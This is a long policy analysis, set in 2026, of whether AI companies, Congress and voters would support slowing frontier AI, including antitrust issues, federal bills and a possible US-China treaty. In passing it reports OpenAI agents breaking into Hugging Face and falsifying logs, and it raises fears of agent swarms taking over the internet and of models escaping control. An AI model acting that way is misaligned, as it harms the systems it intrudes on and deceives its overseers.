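Microsoft and Nvidia have said less about slowing down, but both have taken positions on the tools needed to enforce a limit. In 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that train them. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches, a position that would rule out the remote off switch in the Scher draft.

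OpenAI and Anthropic have each come close to proposing an international limit. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect AI projects above a set size. They also raised the idea of an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI improves each year. OpenAI's 2026 proposals focus on federal law instead.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four levels of possible agreement with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that they range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT missile talks. The newspaper objects that nobody can measure self-improvement from outside a data centre.

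Amodei does not want to reach the top level soon, if ever. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as Quartz reported. By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone can want the option to pause while thinking a pause unwise today, but someone who thinks a pause infeasible is unlikely to press the government to negotiate one.

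### The calls for a slowdown

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved in a way he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

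He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. The United States and its allies seek an agreement with China, as far as they can verify one.

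Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* fairly describes this as support for the argument without any accompanying policy.

Eleven days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before and that this "must be one of those times", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Their requests were more modest. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Altman wanted international standards for measuring risks, rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments. Amodei suggested starting with the biological weapons ban, shared testing standards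 and an incident system. Both said their companies would slow down on their own if safety required it, but neither asked the council for a limit on training.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices".

There is some evidence of AI companies choosing to slow their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on its next model after the July break-in, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90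 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The version Amodei wants in law would add between 360 and 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because the previous model can go on helping with research during each wait. So by Amodei's own reckoning, what Anthropic does voluntarily falls well short of what is needed, and only a rule that also binds its competitors would come close.

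### Employees who want more

Many of the people who build these models would go further than their employers. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

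Some people at AI companies want a slowdown now. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and freeze the most advanced development until a new department had written safety rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no laboratory has solved safety well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as wanting governments to make international coordination a top priority.

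Employees have leverage because companies compete hard for a small number of them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, and says those companies then took more interest in that practice. Employees could press companies to support a treaty in the same way, though those who own shares would also lose money from one.

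### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if Anthropic and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would force them to, a court could treat that as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protection for joint research only partly reduces this risk. Lawfare adds that the possibility of an antitrust case can by itself stop cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

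Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the four companies made an illegal agreement, mainly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They also cite the employees' statement from July as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

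The agreement itself looks like the weak point. Three executives publicly agreed with an essay, but courts usually want evidence that competitors committed to something, not just that they said similar things.

Antitrust officials have mostly been unsympathetic to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He suspects them of building barriers against new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks genuine work on safety is already legal. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these views. It also notes that the usual precedent, a 2014 policy statement, lets companies share technical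 information about cyber threats, which is very different from agreeing when to release a product.

Most experts who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help with joint testing, but it would probably not protect an agreement on the pace of development, the part Amodei cares about most.

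A treaty would avoid most of this antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that lawyers for the subscribers who sued do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The lawsuit therefore gives companies that sincerely want a slowdown a reason to prefer public rules to a private pact.

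### What they ask for in Washington

OpenAI published a framework for federal law in June 2026. It would require companies to submit frontier models to CAISI for testing before release, and would replace state laws on the same risks with a national law. A line-by-line review in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found two large gaps in the testing rule. CAISI could not block a model that performed badly, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. CAISI's small budget makes missed deadlines likely. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the methods for the federal tests exist.

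In the framework, OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI, but its proposed rules would leave most decisions about pace to companies.

Eight days later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further. It calls for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models, and for fines that rise with a company's global revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

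The bill that Anthropic then circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was milder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for the danger Amodei writes about most, a model slowly escaping its developers' control, because it may not look imminently catastrophic until it is too late to go to court. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

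The request for an antitrust waiver also seems to have grown since Amodei's essay, which publicly asked for a narrow one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A real slowdown may need an exemption that broad.

AI executives and companies also fund opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national rulebook instead of separate state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups focus on domestic rules. Their spending matters for a treaty mainly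 because the members of Congress they help elect would also vote on the law to carry it out.

### What a cap would do to the money

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Buyers were paying for models that do not exist yet. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that before the sale Anthropic was describing a potential market of $30 trillion and had made a profit two quarters in a row.

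Suppose, for illustration, that such a company has revenue of $60 billion a year and spends $35 billion on running its models and $40 billion on training new ones, so it loses $15 billion. A strict cap that cuts training spending to $5 billion would give it a profit of $20 billion. If investors pay 20 times annual profit for a business that has stopped growing, the company would then be worth $400 billion. But if they had valued it at $1.5 trillion before the cap because of what its future models might earn, their investment would lose almost three-quarters of its value. The profit might not last either, because rivals would reach the cap too and undercut the company's prices.

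Binding limits on training would also affect AI companies' lenders and landlords. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Under most proposals, data centres could still run existing models, so they would keep some value, but a company that had ordered them for training would have to find other uses for them or pay for idle chips.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait. That suggests investors did not expect the wait to cost much, but the rise doesn't show how they would react to a cap.

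Investors also have some legal power over managers. The law firm Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the risks of a pacing agreement. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because it is a public benefit corporation, which lets them weigh a public purpose against profit. A treaty would remove this legal risk for every company, since shareholders can't successfully sue directors for obeying the law.

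Chip exports divide the industry. Nvidia has long lobbied to sell more chips to China. Anthropic, the company most in favor of an agreement with Beijing, wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking one. Chips are what China would most want from an agreement. If Washington offered them in exchange for inspections, Nvidia would gain customers and Anthropic would face better-equipped rivals.

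### Would companies block a treaty, or use one?

A common claim is that the companies would block any treaty. A limit would cost them future sales, they have the money and access to fight it, and the Senate has not approved a costly environmental limit when the affected industry was united against it.

AI companies would probably oppose a cap as strict as the Scher draft's, but they wouldn't necessarily oppose every treaty. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for incident reporting and common tests, which would burden their companies little and would bind their Chinese competitors too. The companies also have reason to want predictable rules. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, with few published criteria. The industry is also divided, and in September 2026 the president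 was a bigger obstacle to an agreement than Anthropic was.

The rival claim is that leading companies would welcome a treaty because it would protect their position. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Khan describes the audits and tests in OpenAI's framework as a tollbooth for start-ups reaching the frontier.

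This explains a good deal, but only for certain limits. A speed limit keeps companies in roughly the same relative positions, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors, but a fixed ceiling lets everyone else catch up with the leader. A company that cared only about its position would support speed limits and tests and oppose a ceiling, which is close to what Anthropic does. But a company that sincerely feared both runaway AI and Chinese dominance would do the same. Musk's support fits the claim less well, since SpaceXAI is behind, but that support was only three words long and committed him to nothing.

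Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- A binding agreement on testing or incident reports would divide the first two. Companies that block everything would lobby against the law that carried it out, even after praising the idea in New York. Companies protecting their position would support the law.
- A change in the ranking would help too. If Anthropic fell to third place and still wanted a speed limit, self-interest would explain less of its behaviour. If it lost interest, self-interest would explain more.
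- A verified ceiling that bound China equally would test sincerity best, because a leader could support it only by accepting the loss of its lead.
- Internal messages may come out first. If the subscribers' lawsuit survives the early attempts to dismiss it, their lawyers can demand documents on what the four companies expected a slowdown to do to their profits.

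## Congress, domestic AI law and public opinion

A government can keep a promise to limit frontier AI only if it can inspect its own companies and stop them from exceeding those limits. In December 2026, the United States could not reliably do either. Federal officials tested new models when developers let them, and no statute gave them a general power to stop a company from training one. Several bills in Congress would have changed this, but none had passed.

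### Federal powers in December 2026

Suppose the US government had promised other countries that no American company would train a model above a certain size, and one company exceeded that limit. Officials could ask to test the model, but sharing models before release is voluntary under the executive order of June 2026, as ExecutiveGov notes. A test would also come after the model was trained, too late to enforce the limit.

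CAISI, the government's testing centre, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the executive branch created CAISI and that Congress has never formally authorised it. A later administration could therefore probably close it without a congressional vote.

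The US government can sometimes restrain AI companies through pressure, without a law. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. But China would have little reason to rely on such pressure, because a president can apply it to one company and not another, or drop it after an election.

California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for frontier developers. These laws give state officials some information about those developers, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and the federal government cannot promise that a state will keep its law. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and governors and lawmakers of both parties opposed the order (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If those challenges succeeded before Congress passed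 a federal law, American officials would know less about American AI than they do now.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it, to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest companies would also have to give licensed outside verifiers access to unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

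The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. The company could contest the order afterwards. (The bill that Anthropic circulated would have made the government go to court first.)

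These powers would not enforce a cap on training. The secretary could issue an order only after finding that a particular model threatened an imminent catastrophe, and would have to renew that finding every 90 days. A company that exceeded an agreed cap with a harmless model would therefore face no order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold 100 times the one in the Scher draft and lets officials raise it but not lower it. They would need to lower it if better software keeps reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so it would give the Commerce Department little authority over military AI.

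The sponsors' summary does not mention sharing reports with foreign governments. The bill grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. According to FedScoop, that draft directed federal agencies to build coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments" and expressly excluded China.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in the full House in December. By the end of November, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement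 would depend on such information. But without Obernolte, who chairs the House Republicans' policy committee, the bill could lose Republican votes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### A ban, a testing programme and a kill switch

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create much stronger powers. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

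The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, supported by export controls and work with allies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on this. Such an instruction has limited force because Congress cannot make a president negotiate seriously. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could hold a single meeting and report no progress.

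The sponsors' definition of superintelligence would also cause problems abroad, because China is unlikely to accept one that outlaws its companies' current products. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that could include models already on sale. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so this ban would seem to cover some existing systems.

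Domestic critics object to the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called it a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, but his bill would start the pause anyway.

The remaining two bills are narrower. One, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would establish a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The other, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut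 off dangerous accounts. Companies would also have to report each use of these capabilities to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

| Bill | Main new power | International promise it would help to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and approval of models | Licensing or a ban |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, compulsory incident reports and temporary emergency orders | Incident notification |
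| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal assessment and monitoring | Common testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty on companies to be able to shut models down | Incident notification |

Passing a domestic law first can make a treaty easier to approve. Senator Capito supported the Kigali Amendment because Congress had already ordered the same cuts in refrigerants. The FRONTIER Act could likewise make an agreement on reporting AI accidents easier to approve, since American companies would already have to file the reports. Only the Sanders-Casar bill could do the same for a strict limit, and it faces "long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

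### Senators on talks with China

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China. They wanted standards for developing and testing frontier models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical verification of the agreement's terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause.

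That goes far beyond the incident channel the summit produced. But 17 senators are about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty, and these Democrats risked little politically by making demands of a Republican president six weeks before an election. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, went further, calling for a "comprehensive treaty" with a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

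Other Democrats are more suspicious of Beijing. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks after Trump's trip to China in May, Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property. He also sponsors one of the strictest testing proposals in the Senate, so a senator who wants tough rules for American companies does not necessarily want an agreement with China. Andy Kim, a former diplomat, did not oppose talks but wanted to see the details.

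In September Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". He was talking mainly about farm exports and minerals, but Democrats could easily make the same complaint about an AI treaty. Trump would need at least 23 Democratic votes to get one through the Senate.

Some Republicans support talks with China. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor that the two countries needed a dialogue about limits so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit but said it was very important that the United States continue to lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. An incident channel is compatible with that view, but Daines would find it much harder to support a fixed cap that let Chinese companies catch up.

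The Republican leadership has resisted even domestic rules. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Populists in the party disagree. Hawley has sponsored an AI bill, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attended a conference on AI with Sanders. This alliance could help pass a domestic law, but it may not survive a proposal for foreign inspectors, because populist Republicans tend to be hostile to international bodies as well as large technology companies.

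### What the midterms change

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they can call hearings, issue subpoenas and pass bills in the House without any Republican votes. A Democrat will also chair the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so a hostile chairman is less likely to delay an AI treaty, as Jesse Helms did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

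Trump can still decline to negotiate a treaty and veto bills that would prepare for one. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have. So until January 2029, the new majorities can investigate AI companies much more easily than regulate them against Trump's wishes.

Lawmakers may also struggle to organise themselves. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, Saxena reports. A law implementing a cap would probably involve at least as many, because it would deal with chips, data centres, research and foreign inspectors. A single committee on AI would help. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.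 In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

A smaller group may be better prepared for a sudden change in political mood. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to assess the causes of AI accidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. After the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators made progress partly because they already had proposals to work from. The caucus could prepare such proposals for a domestic law, but it would need diplomats to prepare them for a treaty.

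Congress could also make an agreement harder to reach. After a scandal in November over Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one candidate that Lau and colleagues mention, would permanently bar China from buying the best chips or using them remotely. Trump could then not offer those chips in exchange for inspections unless Congress changed the law. Members who wanted such a deal could write an exception for countries that accept verified limits.

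### What the polls measure

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate it, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

That result is weak evidence of support for a treaty. The question concerned regulation in general, while a binding agreement would require accepting foreign inspectors and trusting China to keep its word. Someone could easily want strict rules for OpenAI but reject both. A better poll would ask several groups of voters about the same cap on training. One group would hear only the proposal, another that China had accepted the same inspections, a third that China might cheat, and a fourth that the cap would delay new medicines. Comparing their answers would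 show how well support held up against the arguments opponents would use in a Senate fight.

Polling on data centres gives some idea of how people weigh economic costs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in earlier polling, more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. But large majorities in the November exit poll, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one in their community. Many voters were apparently willing to forgo a benefit they recognised.

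Opposing a nearby data centre is easier than giving up better AI, and people's reasons for doing so differ from the reasons for supporting a treaty. The CBS polling traced scepticism about data centres to concerns about environmental harm and strain on local resources. In a separate 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. An agreement to register data centres and admit inspectors would not address these concerns. A cap on training might do more, because companies would need fewer new data centres.

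### Whether voters care enough

More than half of voters in the CBS exit poll called AI data centres a major factor in their choice. NBC reported a similar result for AI and data centres together, but this is probably not independent confirmation because the networks usually share one exit poll. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to act on AI.

The election gave voters who disliked AI a chance to express it, but it was not a referendum on AI, and certainly not on a treaty. In the exit poll, about nine in ten voters also called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. People who voted for Democrats were mostly voting against Trump, whose approval rating was 38%.

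A treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes in the new Senate, so Republican voters matter most. Most of them opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that it was safe to ignore them on this issue, except in a close race. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres central to his campaign.

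Public support has not been enough to get treaties ratified in the past. Polls in 1999 showed that most Americans favoured the nuclear test ban, but the Senate rejected it. Supporting a treaty wins a senator few votes, while its opponents often care about it intensely.

The public had more influence on ozone policy, though less directly. Shoppers began buying fewer aerosols before Washington restricted them and asked other countries to follow. AI policy could develop similarly if voters pushed Congress to regulate American developers, and those developers then wanted their Chinese rivals to face the same rules. This would lead more naturally to common testing and incident reports than to a cap.

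Trump cannot run again, so voters have more influence over the people who want to succeed him. By late September 2026, two Democratic governors whom the Los Angeles Times lists as possible 2028 candidates had acted on AI. Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan to regulate it, and Gavin Newsom of California had ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.
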